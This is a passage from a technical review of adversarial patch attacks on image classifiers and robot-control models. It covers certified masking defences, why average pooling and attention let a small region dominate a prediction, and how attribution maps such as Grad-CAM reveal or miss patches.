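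Masking barely lowers clean accuracy because the classification of an ordinary photograph rarely depends on one small region. When Xiang and colleagues deleted every possible 6-by-6 window from BagNet-17's map in turn, average accuracy on ImageNette fell only from 95.9% to 95.8%. In 7.3% of photographs, the network was wrong with at least one of the windows deleted, but it already misclassified 4.1% with nothing deleted. A patch has to concentrate its evidence in one place, unlike a real object, which usually leaves evidence in several. This difference may be smaller on datasets with less distinct classes.

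The same idea works less well in a network with wide receptive fields. Yu and colleagues applied PatchGuard to an ordinary ResNet-50, using a window of 4 by 4 locations, about a third of the final map. Accuracy under an adaptive attack was 33.8%, compared with 0.3% for the unprotected network and 59.6% with clipping. A patch can affect locations outside the window, so masking the strongest window doesn't remove all of the patch's influence. The mask also removes much of the scene, and clean accuracy fell to 67.0%.

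### The cost of keeping features local

If a patch does more harm when it affects more features, a smaller receptive field should reduce the gap between clean and certified accuracy. For PatchGuard on ImageNette, shrinking the field from 33 to 17 pixels reduced the gap against 3% patches from 14.2 to 11.8 percentage points. Shrinking it further to 9 pixels reduced the gap only to 11.7 points and lowered both accuracies by more than three points.

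*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied the trade-off more systematically on ImageNet. The defence divides a network into two parts. The first has small receptive fields and runs once to produce a feature map. The second, which may have wide receptive fields, runs on copies of that map, each with a different region masked. If the division comes early, the network can combine evidence from distant parts of the image but must repeat most of its computation for every mask. If the division comes at the end, very little computation is repeated.

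The results below are for 2% patches. Some versions use a vision transformer, and one of them limits each feature to a strip of the image 32 pixels wide.

| Network and defence | Receptive field (pixels) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defence | 427 or 483 | 80.1% | 0% | 296 |
| PatchGuard, BagNet | 17 | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177 |
| PatchCURE, BagNet | 17 | 65.4% | 44.1% | 115 |
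| PatchCURE, BagNet | 33 | 70.8% | 42.2% | 137 |
| PatchCURE, BagNet | 45 | 72.4% | 34.9% | 133 |
| PatchCURE, transformer with strips | 224 × 32 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 190 |
| PatchCURE, transformer with masked images | Whole image | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2 |

The three BagNet versions of PatchCURE show the effect of receptive field size most clearly. As the field grows from 17 to 45 pixels, clean accuracy rises by 7 points and certified accuracy falls by about 9. A wider field lets the patch affect more features, so the defence must mask more of them. But certified accuracy allows for every feature the patch might affect, so an actual patch might gain less from the wider field.

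Comparing PatchCURE with PatchGuard shows that certified accuracy depends on more than receptive-field size. Both use a 17-pixel BagNet, but PatchCURE's certified accuracy is 18 points higher. Better training explains part of this, since the undefended BagNet scored 67.3% in the PatchCURE study and 56.5% in the PatchGuard study. PatchCURE also uses a different masking method.

That method comes from PatchCleanser, a defence that masks parts of the image before the patch can influence any features. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with nine masks of 100 by 100 pixels, placed so that at least one covers a 39-pixel patch wherever it lies. The defence certifies a photograph if the network still gives the right class under every pair of masks. The proof works with any classifier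 because one of the masks removes the patch completely. But that mask removes both the patch's reach across the features and the large feature values it produces, so PatchCleanser's success is little evidence of how a patch comes to dominate a prediction.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists PatchCleanser at 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against patches covering 2% of the image. Saha and colleagues had already reached 62.3% certified accuracy against 3% patches by training a vision transformer on the masks that were hardest for it. Training with random masks gave 58.1%. Newer defences still use earlier masking methods as baselines. *CertMask* (2025) compares its results with PatchCleanser's, and *MRCert* (2026) calls PatchCURE the state of the art among masking defences.

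Much higher certified accuracy figures usually refer to a weaker guarantee. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which guarantees a warning whenever a patch causes a wrong prediction on a certified image but doesn't have to recover the right class. On ImageNet with 2% patches, its gap between clean and certified accuracy was 0.1 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for the best earlier method. A warning is useful where a person or another system can take over.

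Certified accuracy can also be far below accuracy under an actual patch. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 images of traffic signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, the defence certified 4.8% of the images but classified 74.6% correctly when they contained an adversarial patch. Training the network on masked images raised certified accuracy to 60.0% and accuracy under attack to 85.7%.

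The researchers made these patches for the undefended network, so the attack wasn't adaptive, and a better patch could have caused more errors. Accuracy under the best possible patch must lie between the certified and measured figures, which are about 70 percentage points apart for the ordinarily trained network. Most of the increase in certified accuracy may therefore come from a better proof, made possible by more reliable predictions on masked images, and only a smaller part from greater resistance to these patches.

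## Whether average pooling is necessary for the failure

A patch can dominate a prediction without global average pooling. VGG16 doesn't use it, yet classified Brown and colleagues' tabletop as a toaster when their sticker was on it. They optimised the sticker against all five of their networks together, three of which average their final feature maps. Since the same sticker was optimised for both designs and fooled VGG16 in practice, the two designs probably share a weakness.

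### How a large value travels through VGG

VGG16's last convolution produces 14 by 14 locations with 512 numbers each. A max-pooling layer then keeps the largest value of each channel in every 2-by-2 block, which leaves 49 vectors, the same number as in ResNet-50. Instead of averaging them, the network lays all 25,088 numbers end to end and feeds them into a layer of 4,096 units. Each unit has a separate weight for every number at every location. If the matrix $A_{ij}$ holds the weights for the location in row $i$ and column $j$, the layer's output is

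$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} f_{ij} + c\Big)$$

Two more fully connected layers turn $h$ into the 1,000 logits.

The expression in brackets is a sum over locations. Average pooling followed by a linear classifier is the case in which every location has the same weights, divided by 49. In both designs, a feature vector that is ten times as long adds ten times as much to the sum.

The later layers don't limit large values either. Let $F$ be everything after the last feature map, $f$ the scene's features, and $s\,d$ the change that the patch causes, where $d$ is a fixed pattern and $s$ its strength. ReLU, max pooling and multiplication by weights all preserve scale, so doubling their input doubles their output. Only the added constants break this rule, and they matter less as the input grows. It follows that

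$$\frac{F(f + s\,d)}{s} \to F_0(d) \quad \text{as } s \to \infty$$

where $F_0$ is the same set of layers without the constants. If the patch's features are strong enough, the class that ranks first is the one that $d$ would produce by itself, whatever the scene contains.

This argument doesn't establish how strong the features have to be. Yu and colleagues measured feature norms in ResNet-50, and all three networks in their clipping tests use average pooling. The claim that long vectors play a role in VGG is therefore based more on the arithmetic than on measurements.

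Separate weights for each location can also make a patch's effect depend on its position. If the weights linking a feature to "toaster" are three times as large at the centre as in the corner, a patch in the corner needs a vector three times as long for the same effect. Average pooling treats all locations alike, so in ResNet-50 position matters only through the convolutions before the pooling. A universal patch for VGG has to produce features that favour its target at most locations. Such features evidently exist, because Brown's patch still fooled VGG16 in most photographs when Chou's group placed it at random.

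### What max pooling would change

Global max pooling keeps the largest value of each channel over the whole map, so a single long vector isn't divided by 49. In the earlier worked example, using the highest local logit instead of the average cut the score that a single location needs from 240 to just over 12. The exact threshold would differ in a real network, because the largest values of different channels can come from different locations and the logit can no longer be split into a contribution from each location. Still, the patch only has to exceed the scene's highest values in the channels that matter, however many other locations support the true class.

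Under max pooling, a second location with the same response adds nothing. Max pooling therefore favours small, intense patches, and its disadvantage compared with average pooling shrinks as patches get larger.

Comparing VGG16 with ResNet-50 can't isolate the effect of pooling, because the two networks also differ in depth, skip connections and receptive field. A direct test would be to train copies of one network that differ only in the final pooling step, then optimise a separate universal patch against each. Xu's group compared pooling methods in this way, but used faint noise instead of patches.

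### Combining locations by attention

A vision transformer cuts the photograph into squares, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each one into a vector called a token. A 224-pixel photograph gives 196 of these. Many transformers add a class token, which collects information from the others, and compute the class scores from that token alone. Each layer derives a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from every token. The new content of token $i$ is a weighted average of all the values, with weights

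$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key.

Average pooling gives every location a weight of 1/49 whatever it contains, whereas attention computes the weights from the content. If the other 196 tokens all score 0, a token with a score of 5.3 receives half the weight, and one with a score of 7.5 receives 90%. One token can thus supply nearly all that the others take in, even if its value vector has an ordinary length. Length by itself also helps a token dominate less than it would in a convolutional network, because transformers typically rescale each token before computing attention.

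Three groups tested what this means for patches. Each group optimised a separate 16-by-16-pixel square, about 0.5% of the image, for each photograph. In their main tests, they counted any wrong class as a success.

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, took the most care to make the networks comparable, training ResNets with exactly the same settings as DeiT transformers of similar size. Training details can matter a great deal. Two versions of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 that differed only in their normalisation had error rates of 51.3% and 71.1% under a patch. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, used the official pretrained weights and placed the patch where the transformer's attention was strongest or, for ResNets, where the gradients were largest. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, also used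 pretrained networks but kept the patch in a fixed position.

| Study | Transformer | Patch position | Transformer still correct | ResNet-50 still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | DeiT-S | Aligned with one token | 38.5% | 69.4% |
| Fu and colleagues | DeiT-S | Chosen for each photograph | 6.25% | 24.0% |
| Lovisotto and colleagues | DeiT-B | Top left corner | 13.1% | 49.0% |
| Lovisotto and colleagues | DeiT-B | Centre | 11.7% | 31.1% |
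| Lovisotto and colleagues | ViT-B | Top left corner | 0.1% | 49.0% |

In every row of Gu's figures, the transformer does worse than ResNet-50. These transformers use a class token instead of a final average, which confirms that the failure doesn't require average pooling. The rows are not directly comparable with one another because they count only photographs that both networks classified correctly at first.

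In Lovisotto's tests, moving the patch from the corner to the centre lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by another 18 percentage points but had little effect on the transformers. Gu's group found the same pattern, and central patches still did more damage to ResNets when the photograph's main object was in a corner. This is expected from the receptive field, because much of a corner patch's influence in a convolutional network falls outside the image, whereas attention connects every token directly to every other.

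Patches for transformers have a specific weakness in their dependence on the grid of squares, which *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) identifies as a limit of earlier attacks. When Gu and colleagues shifted finished patches by one pixel, the patches fooled DeiT-S only 0.3% of the time. A shift of 16 pixels, which lines the patch up with the next square, raised this to 8.4%, still far below the 61.5% at the original position. But a patch optimised at an unaligned position succeeded 47.9% of the time, so alignment helps the attacker but isn't essential.

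### Disagreements about transformers

The three groups disagree about how general the transformers' disadvantage is. Fu and colleagues found that their largest networks were almost equally accurate under attack, at 22.1% for DeiT-B and 22.6% for ResNet-152. Adding a term to the attack that rewards drawing attention to the patch lowered DeiT-B's accuracy to 19.0%. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components (2022)* cites work by Bai and colleagues in which DeiTs and ResNets trained with similar augmentations were about equally robust to patches. Gu's group also matched the training but found that DeiT-S failed twice as often as ResNet-50.

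Fu's and Gu's groups got opposite results for weak perturbations. When Fu's group allowed each pixel in the square to change by at most 8 levels out of 255, the smallest DeiT kept 57.6% accuracy and ResNet-18 kept 45.3%. In Fu's tests, the transformers were weaker only when the changes were large. Gu's group tested a similarly faint patch, which fooled the smallest DeiT in 11.2% of cases and ResNet-18 in 2.9%. The difference in training and Fu's choice of the most sensitive position are both plausible reasons for the disagreement.

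Researchers also disagree about whether patches normally work through attention. Gu and colleagues argue that they do, and their best evidence comes from other architectures. Mixer, which splits the image into squares but has no attention, failed in 31.4% of cases, about as often as ResNet-50. Swin, whose attention operates within local windows, was also about as robust as the convolutional networks. Dividing all attention scores by a constant, which evens out the weights, made DeiT more resistant. In the example above, dividing by 2 would cut the leading token's weight from 90% to 18%.

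Lovisotto and colleagues object that ordinary attacks make little use of attention. An attacker improves a patch by following gradients, and they found that in a typical layer the gradient through the attention weights was about a twentieth of the gradient through the values. An ordinary patch may therefore change what a token contributes more than how heavily other tokens weight it. Attention can still move towards a patch, even if the optimiser gained little from moving it.

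To attack the attention weights directly, Lovisotto's group optimized the patch so that its key scored highly with all the queries. One key can match most queries at once because, in trained transformers, the queries tend to lie close together, with the keys in a separate cluster some distance away. Moving a key towards the queries therefore raises its score with nearly all of them. If queries and keys were intermingled, moving closer to some queries would mean moving away from others. Training also gives transformers large weights that amplify such a move. In ViT-B's first layer, the largest stretching factor was 61, compared with 0.8 before training.

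The extra reward reduced ViT-B's accuracy from 13.5% to 2.6%. Adding momentum to the ordinary attack, a standard optimiser improvement, reduced it to 3.1%, so part of the apparent robustness came from weak optimisation in general. When Lovisotto's group tested Fu's attention term, it only reduced DeiT-B's accuracy to 52.9%, compared with 16.8% for the ordinary attack with momentum. The group attributes this to the term's use of attention weights after softmax, where gradients can be very small.

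The attention reward added little when the attacker wanted a specific class. With momentum, ordinary patches made DeiT-B predict the target class in 75.2% of photographs, and the reward raised this to only 77.1%. ResNet-50 predicted the target class in 38.9%. The transformer was again easier to fool, but this test gives no evidence that the attacker had to aim at attention to control the predicted class.

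Lovisotto's strongest causal evidence comes from DETR, an object detector that passes a ResNet's feature map through a transformer. Its detection score on 100 images was 53.0 without a patch. A patch covering less than 0.64% of the image, optimised partly to attract attention, reduced the score to 21.0, even though the score excluded detections that mostly overlapped the patch. When the researchers replaced one of at least 625 tokens with the version computed from the unpatched image, the score rose to 51.9. For a patch optimised without the attention reward, the same replacement raised the score only from 34.9 to 39.0. A single location can thus disrupt detection across the image through attention, but patches optimised without that reward evidently spread their effect over more locations.

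### Robot-control models

More recent evidence about attention comes from π0, a robot-control model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) attacked it with a universal patch that covered about 2% of the wrist camera's image. The patch caused failure in 99.8% of the tasks that the robot could otherwise complete, compared with 3.7% for a patch of random pixels.

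For one task, picking up a black bowl, Tae and Lee measured the share of attention from the word "bowl" that went to the image area under the patch. That area holds 3.5% of the camera's visual tokens. It received 1.7% of the attention without the patch and 28% to 33% with it. They had optimised the patch to disturb the planned movements, with no explicit reward for attracting attention.

The measurement covers the first three steps of one failed attempt, averaged over layers and heads. Tae and Lee didn't report how much attention the random patch drew, and that patch might also stand out against a gripper. They also didn't restore the original attention to see whether the robot recovered.

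In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) did intervene inside a related model, π0.5, but on a different quantity. They found an internal feature that tracked the presence of a patch and suppressed that feature whenever a detector flagged a patch. Task success rose from 26.0% to 32.4%, compared with 54.4% without an attack. With perfect detection it reached only 29.2%, so the benefit is small and its size uncertain. Most of the damage seems to occur through mechanisms other than this feature.

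Results from these models apply only partly to classifiers. A robot-control model has no list of classes in which one logit must overtake another, and a small early error can grow as the arm moves. A patch can therefore make a task fail without dominating any single output. The attention figures make it plausible that small regions can still capture attention in current transformers, but they provide no evidence about how a convolutional network averages its features.

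### What is specific to averaging

A ResNet-50 logit can be split exactly into 49 equally weighted local shares because the network uses average pooling. Yu's estimate of how long the patch's vectors must be also depends on averaging. VGG, max pooling and attention would each need a different calculation.

The more general condition is that the network combines locations without a low limit on any one location's share of the result. In convolutional networks, a patch gains a larger share by producing large features, because ReLU has no upper bound and averaging, max pooling and fully connected layers all pass large values on. In transformers, a patch can also gain share through the attention weights, which can approach 1 for a single token. Clipping feature norms lowers the limit in convolutional networks, and smoothing attention lowers it in transformers. The evidence for clipping is stronger,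 since Yu's group tested it with universal patches optimised against the defended networks, whereas Gu's tests of smoothing used patches made for single photographs.

*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) protects a transformer at an earlier stage, by smoothing out suspicious pixels before the transformer computes any tokens. Its reported accuracy is 79.8% without patches and 46.3% with four patches that each cover 1% of the image. Because the filter weakens the patches, this result doesn't show how much the combining step contributes.

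Even if the combining step doesn't tightly limit how much one region can contribute, that is also not enough for a small region to dominate the prediction. Brown's picture of a real toaster passed through the same layers as the optimised patch but was much less effective at changing the classifier's prediction.

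## What attribution maps show when a patch is present

An attribution map is a heat map that estimates how much each region of an image contributes to a class score. For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows the correct map in advance, so a map that looks sensible may still be wrong. A patch gives researchers a case they can check. If changing only the pixels in one square turns the prediction from "banana" to "toaster", a good map for "toaster" should highlight that square.

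Attribution maps can also help show how a patch comes to dominate the prediction. The patch should appear as a bright spot if it works by producing large feature values, but it may barely show up if it works by disrupting the features computed from the rest of the scene.

### Three kinds of map

The simplest map is the input gradient. For class $k$ and image $x$, it is

$$M_k(x) = \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}$$

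A large value means a tiny change to that pixel would change the logit a lot. The raw map is grainy because the gradient can differ sharply between neighbouring pixels. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

The gradient measures how sensitive the logit is to each input, which can differ from how much that input contributes. In a network that average-pools 49 locations, the gradient of the logit with respect to the last feature vectors is $w_k/49$ at every location, whether that location responds to a patch or to a bare wall. The gradient with respect to the pixels varies because the ReLUs in earlier layers pass it along some paths and block it along others. But it isn't multiplied by the strength of the response, so a patch stands out only if it opens more paths, or stronger ones, than the scene does.

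Grad-CAM includes the strength of the response. It works on a feature map, usually the last one. Let $f_{ijm}$ be channel $m$ of the feature vector in row $i$ and column $j$. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight, which is the gradient averaged over all locations:

$$\alpha_m^k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial f_{ijm}}$$

It then adds up the weighted channels at each location and replaces negative totals with zero:

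$$G_{ij}^k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_m \alpha_m^k f_{ijm}\Big)$$

Software enlarges this 7-by-7 grid to the size of the photograph, which makes the map smooth but blurry.

An occlusion map needs no gradients. The experimenter covers a small box $B$, runs the network on the altered image $x_B$, and records how far the logit falls:

$$O_k(B) = z_k(x) - z_k(x_B)$$

Sliding the box across the image produces the map. This tests the causal effect of many small regions, but it is slow because each position of the box needs a separate run of the network, and an 11-by-11-pixel box has 45,796 possible positions in a 224-by-224-pixel image. The result also depends on the size of the box, since a small box hides only a small part of a large patch.

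### Grad-CAM after average pooling

For a network that averages its last feature map and then applies one linear layer, Grad-CAM has a simple meaning. The class logit is the mean of 49 local logits plus a constant, so its gradient with respect to channel $m$ is $w_{km}/49$ at every location. Averaging 49 equal numbers changes nothing, and therefore

$$G_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{49}\max(0,\ w_k\cdot f_{ij})$$

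The map shows what each location contributes to the logit, with the negative contributions removed.

A patch that dominates the prediction through large features must show high values on such a map. Suppose that it controls twelve locations, each with a local logit of 39 for "toaster", as in the earlier example, and that each of the other 37 locations has a local logit of 1. The twelve locations then contribute 468 of the total of 505, or 93%. The attacker can't hide the patch by making its feature vectors shorter and better aligned with the "toaster" weights, because the map and the logit depend on the same product of length and alignment.

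The equality fails for VGG, whose fully connected layers have separate weights for each location. Grad-CAM averages over locations and so loses these differences. Suppose one channel has a weight of 10 for "toaster" at the patch's location and −0.25 at each of the other 48. The average is (10 − 12)/49, slightly below zero. A patch that strongly excites this channel raises the "toaster" score, yet Grad-CAM multiplies the channel's response by a negative number and leaves the location dark.

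### Ordinary patches on the map

In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) measured how much of a Grad-CAM map falls inside a patch. They tested VGG19 with batch normalisation on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. For each photograph, they chose a wrong class at random as the target and optimised a 64-by-64-pixel patch for it. They placed the patch in the top left corner to keep it off the main object. The network ranked the target class first in 99.98% of cases. In the maps for that class, the patch held 76.3% of the heat on average, although it covered 8.2% of the image.

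They repeated the test on 5,000 photographs with two networks that average their final features. The patch contained 61.9% of the heat in ResNet-34 and 71.3% in DenseNet-121. If the ResNet-34 map comes from the last layer, its figure can be converted into local logits. The 64-pixel patch has the area of four of the 49 locations, so the evidence for the target was about 18 times as strong per location inside the patch as outside it. This estimate is rough because enlarging the map blurs the patch's edges.

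Yu's group found a much smaller ratio, 3.4, for universal patches in ResNet-50, but they compared the lengths of feature vectors, regardless of direction. The heat measures only evidence for one class, and a random photograph contains little evidence for a randomly chosen class.

The patch's share of the heat fell to 50.9% in VGG19-BN when Subramanya and colleagues let the patch cause any wrong prediction. The easiest wrong class is probably often one that the scene already supports, such as a similar breed of dog, in which case more of the heat falls on the rest of the scene.

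A bright spot on the patch doesn't prove that the map has found the pixels that matter. The masking experiment in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* addresses this. It ranked the pixels by integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, such as a black one, to the photograph $x$, and multiplies the result by the change in the pixel:

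$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + a(x-x')\big)\,da$$

Of 1,000 photographs, the banana patch fooled Inception v3 on 347, the toaster patch on 376, and a 50-pixel baseball patch made by Karmon's method on 747. Blackening the top 0.4% of pixels, at most about 360 in a 299-by-299-pixel image, changed the label in 98.1% to 99.7% of these successful cases. A caption in the paper gives "nearly 80%", apparently for a plot that includes patches covering up to 40% of the image, and the text doesn't explain the difference. By either figure, patched images changed label more often than unpatched ones, which did so 33% of the time under the same masking.

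However, the same masking also changed the labels of 71% to 97% of images that contained faint adversarial noise and no patch. The two highest rates, 95% and 97%, were for attacks designed to find the smallest change that produces an error. Their images lie close to the boundary between two classes, where almost any disturbance can change the label. If a patch fools the network on barely a third of photographs, many of the misclassified images may also lie near that boundary. The test would be more convincing if it also blackened the same number of random pixels inside the patch.

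Checking whether masking the highlighted region restores the correct class is more informative. Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023), in *Jujutsu*, placed universal patches covering 5% to 7% of the image at random positions in ImageNet photographs. Their defence draws a box covering about 20% of the image around the peak of a smoothed gradient map. When they masked the whole box in the images that the defence flagged, ResNet-50 classified 75.2% of all the patched photographs correctly. A box that missed the patch would rarely restore the correct class, so for ordinary universal patches, the peak of a smoothed map usually seems to mark the cause of the error.

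### Using patches to score attribution methods

Because the experimenter knows where the patch is, its outline can serve as an answer key. Lin, Shafiee and colleagues (2019), in *Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?*, introduced a score called Impact Coverage. If $P$ is the set of pixels in the patch and $T$ is the set that an attribution method highlights, the score for one image is

$$\frac{|T\cap P|}{|T\cup P|}$$

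It is 1 if the two regions match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap.

The study tested four methods on ResNet-50, using Brown's patches at five sizes. LIME hides random groups of pixels and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Expected Gradients is a version of integrated gradients that starts from many training images instead of one blank image. Some of the study's researchers also developed the fourth method, GSInquire. In a second test, the researchers removed each highlighted region and counted how often the prediction changed or its confidence fell by at least half.

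| Method | Impact Coverage | Prediction changed or confidence halved |
|---|---|---|
| GSInquire | 13.9–20.0% | 64.5–68.9% |
| SHAP | 2.9–3.5% | 36.3–43.2% |
| Expected Gradients | 1.8–2.6% | 35.0–42.8% |
| LIME | 0.4–1.5% | 8.7–10.8% |

Impact Coverage penalises small regions heavily, so a score of 3% is less bad than it looks. A method that highlights a tenth of the patch and nothing else scores only 10%, even though every highlighted pixel is in the right place. SHAP's regions overlapped little with the patches, yet removing those regions had a strong effect in about 40% of cases. LIME did badly on both measures when patches were present, but removing its regions from unpatched photographs had a strong effect in 38% of cases, so the patches seem to have caused it particular trouble.

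*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) removes the bias against small regions by always selecting as many pixels as the patch contains. If a share $s$ of the selected pixels lies inside the patch, the score is $s/(2-s)$, so a method with half of them inside scores one third. The paper compares 14 methods on ResNet-18, using 256 correctly classified photographs from each of three datasets. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that scores whole segments of an image, did significantly better than the rest.

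The ranking partly reflects the shape of the maps. A patch is one solid block, as is the brightest area of a coarse map, whereas gradient methods tend to scatter their brightest pixels. Gevaert and colleagues suggest this explanation, and finer methods such as Expected Gradients did better on some of their other measures. Grad-CAM has a further advantage in ResNet-18. Because that network averages its features, Grad-CAM shows the local logits through which a patch can dominate the prediction.

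KernelSHAP's success is hard to reconcile with SHAP's 3% in the earlier study. The rule about region size may explain much of the difference, and the two groups may also have used different versions of SHAP. A good Impact Coverage score is only evidence that a method finds ordinary patches. It provides little information about maps of unaltered photographs, where the evidence for a class is usually less concentrated.

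### Patches that stay dark

Subramanya and colleagues also optimised patches to make networks predict a target class without the patch being highlighted on the Grad-CAM map. One of the networks they tested was GAIN, which is based on VGG19 and had extra training to make its Grad-CAM maps more accurate. For GAIN, they used photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 classes, and targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability.

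| Network | Ordinary patch, target ranked first | Ordinary patch, share of heat | Modified patch, target ranked first | Modified patch, share of heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19-BN | 99.98% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 100.0% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |
| GAIN | 94.3% | 37.9% | 94.7% | 3.2% |

A map that spread its heat evenly over the image would put 8.2% of it inside the patch. The modified patches held no more than that share, and most held less. Keeping the heat on the patch this low reduced the attack's success rate by 22 percentage points on VGG19-BN but did not reduce it on GAIN, a network whose training is meant to make its maps trustworthy.

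A conspicuously dark square in the map could also reveal a patch, so another test made the map more even, with 15.0% of the heat in the patch and 7.6% in the opposite top corner. The classifier still predicted the patch's class for 83.5% of images.

The patches in the table were image-specific, but the effect also occurs with universal ones. Subramanya's group made one ordinary and one modified universal patch for each of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes and tested them on GAIN. No modified patch held more than 3.7% of the heat, yet 17 of the 20 still made the classifier predict the patch's class on at least 93% of the test images. The "cow" patch was the clear failure, at 34.3%.

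Some of the ordinary universal patches received as little heat as the modified ones, although they weren't optimised to do so. The median share of heat on a patch was about 84%, but the "bus" patch held 0.0% and the "potted plant" patch 1.1%, even though they imposed their classes on 92.6% and 98.7% of images. These two patches are a bigger problem for Grad-CAM than the modified ones, because they show that the map can miss a patch even when the attacker isn't trying to evade it. Grad-CAM's averaging of location-specific weights may explain this if GAIN keeps VGG's fully connected layers.

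A patch is harder to hide from an occlusion map. On GAIN, an ordinary patch accounted for 80.4% of the heat in the occlusion map, and a patch that Subramanya's group had optimised only against Grad-CAM accounted for 31.6%. They describe the modified patch as hidden in both the Grad-CAM and occlusion maps. That seems too strong, since 31.6% is almost four times the patch's share of the area. The result does show that a patch can be partly hidden from a method it was not optimised against.

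Dutta and Zhang also found that an attribution map can be strongest outside the patch that causes the prediction. They used image-specific patches that people can barely see: 28 study participants picked out the patched image only 4.2% of the time. The patches covered 14% of the image, but the peak of the Grad-CAM map lay outside them in 53.7% of cases for ResNet-50 and in 72% to 81% for VGG16 and two versions of the Swin transformer.

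A randomly placed peak would fall inside such a patch 14% of the time. The peak of ResNet-50's map fell inside the patch in 46% of cases, more than three times the rate expected by chance. For the larger Swin transformer, the rate was 19%, barely better than chance. The paper doesn't specify whether the maps explain the target class or the original one, which matters a great deal because a map for the original class wouldn't be expected to highlight the patch. The position of a single peak is also a cruder measure than the share of heat inside the patch, because a patch can hold most of the heat while one pixel elsewhere is slightly brighter.

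### How a patch can win without lighting up

Part of the mismatch comes from the coarseness of the map, whose cells are 32 pixels wide in ResNet-50. Enlarging the map also typically shifts the heat about 16 pixels too far right and down, because the software treats the centres of the seven columns' receptive fields as running from pixel 16 to pixel 208 instead of from 0 to 192. This shift can move a peak near the edge of a patch across its border. These errors can't explain a patch that holds 0% of the heat.

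Grad-CAM can hide much larger effects because it removes negative values. Suppose the local logit for "toaster" is −10 at 30 of the 49 locations, and a patch raises all 30 to 0. The class logit rises by 300/49, or about 6.1, which is enough to raise the probability of "toaster" against a single rival class from 50% to above 99%. Grad-CAM shows zero at those 30 locations both with and without the patch.

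A patch can also change the prediction by lowering the true class's score, which the target class's map doesn't show. Suppose "toaster" has a local logit of 1 at all 49 locations, while "banana" has 12 at each of 20 locations and 0 elsewhere. "Banana" leads by 240 to 49. If the patch cuts the banana logit to 2 at each of those 20 locations, "toaster" wins by 49 to 40, but its map is still even. A map of the difference between the two logits, with negative values kept, would show the change.

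Both examples require the patch to affect locations far from its own position, which ResNet's wide receptive fields allow. ResNet-34 gives the clearest evidence that this happens. That network averages its features, so a map from its last layer shows the actual contributions to the logit. The modified patch held 8.2% of the positive evidence for its class. The rest lay elsewhere, although the class was chosen at random and little in the scene should have supported it. The patch must have created most of that distant evidence or removed the evidence for other classes.

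Kim's group measured a standard deviation of about 96 pixels for ResNet-34's effective receptive field, or three cells of the last feature map, and only about 33 pixels for VGG-16's. A smaller effective receptive field may be one reason why keeping the patch dark in the attribution map weakened the attack more on VGG19-BN than on ResNet-34, although the two networks differ in many other ways.

In networks with average pooling, Grad-CAM correctly shows which locations in the last feature map hold the evidence for a class, but the evidence at a location can come from pixels far outside the corresponding block of the image. Subramanya and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM doesn't reliably show the true cause of a prediction, but for these networks the problem is more precisely how people read the map. For VGG, the map can also be wrong about which locations hold the evidence.

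These results also limit what can be inferred about large feature values from a dark patch. The modified patches show that a patch can determine the prediction without concentrating the evidence for its class. They don't show that ordinary patches work this way, and the maps of ordinary patches mostly indicate the opposite. The modified patches were also less successful on three of the four networks, which suggests that concentrated evidence is easier for an optimiser to produce when its objective doesn't discourage it.

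### Defences that search saliency maps

Many defences assume that a patch is the most salient part of the image. According to Dutta and Zhang, an early defence by Jamie Hayes (2018) used a saliency map to locate the patch and then reconstructed that area.

The defence by Chen and colleagues uses the map only to locate a possible patch. They noticed that the peak of a SmoothGrad map sometimes falls on a harmless detail, because one very bright pixel can produce it. They therefore average the map over a window 51 pixels wide, assuming that a patch contains many bright pixels close together. The defence then copies the suspicious box into the least salient part of two other photographs, and raises an alarm if the network gives both the same class as the original image.

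On ImageNet, this test detected 93.4% of successful patches that covered 5% of the image and 99.7% of those that covered 7%, with false alarms on about 4% of clean photographs. On a dataset of faces, it detected only 69.1% of the 5% patches. Chen's group also ran the detection system by Chou and colleagues on their ImageNet patches, and it detected 73.0%. Chou's group had reported much better results, but on patches that covered about 25% of the image.

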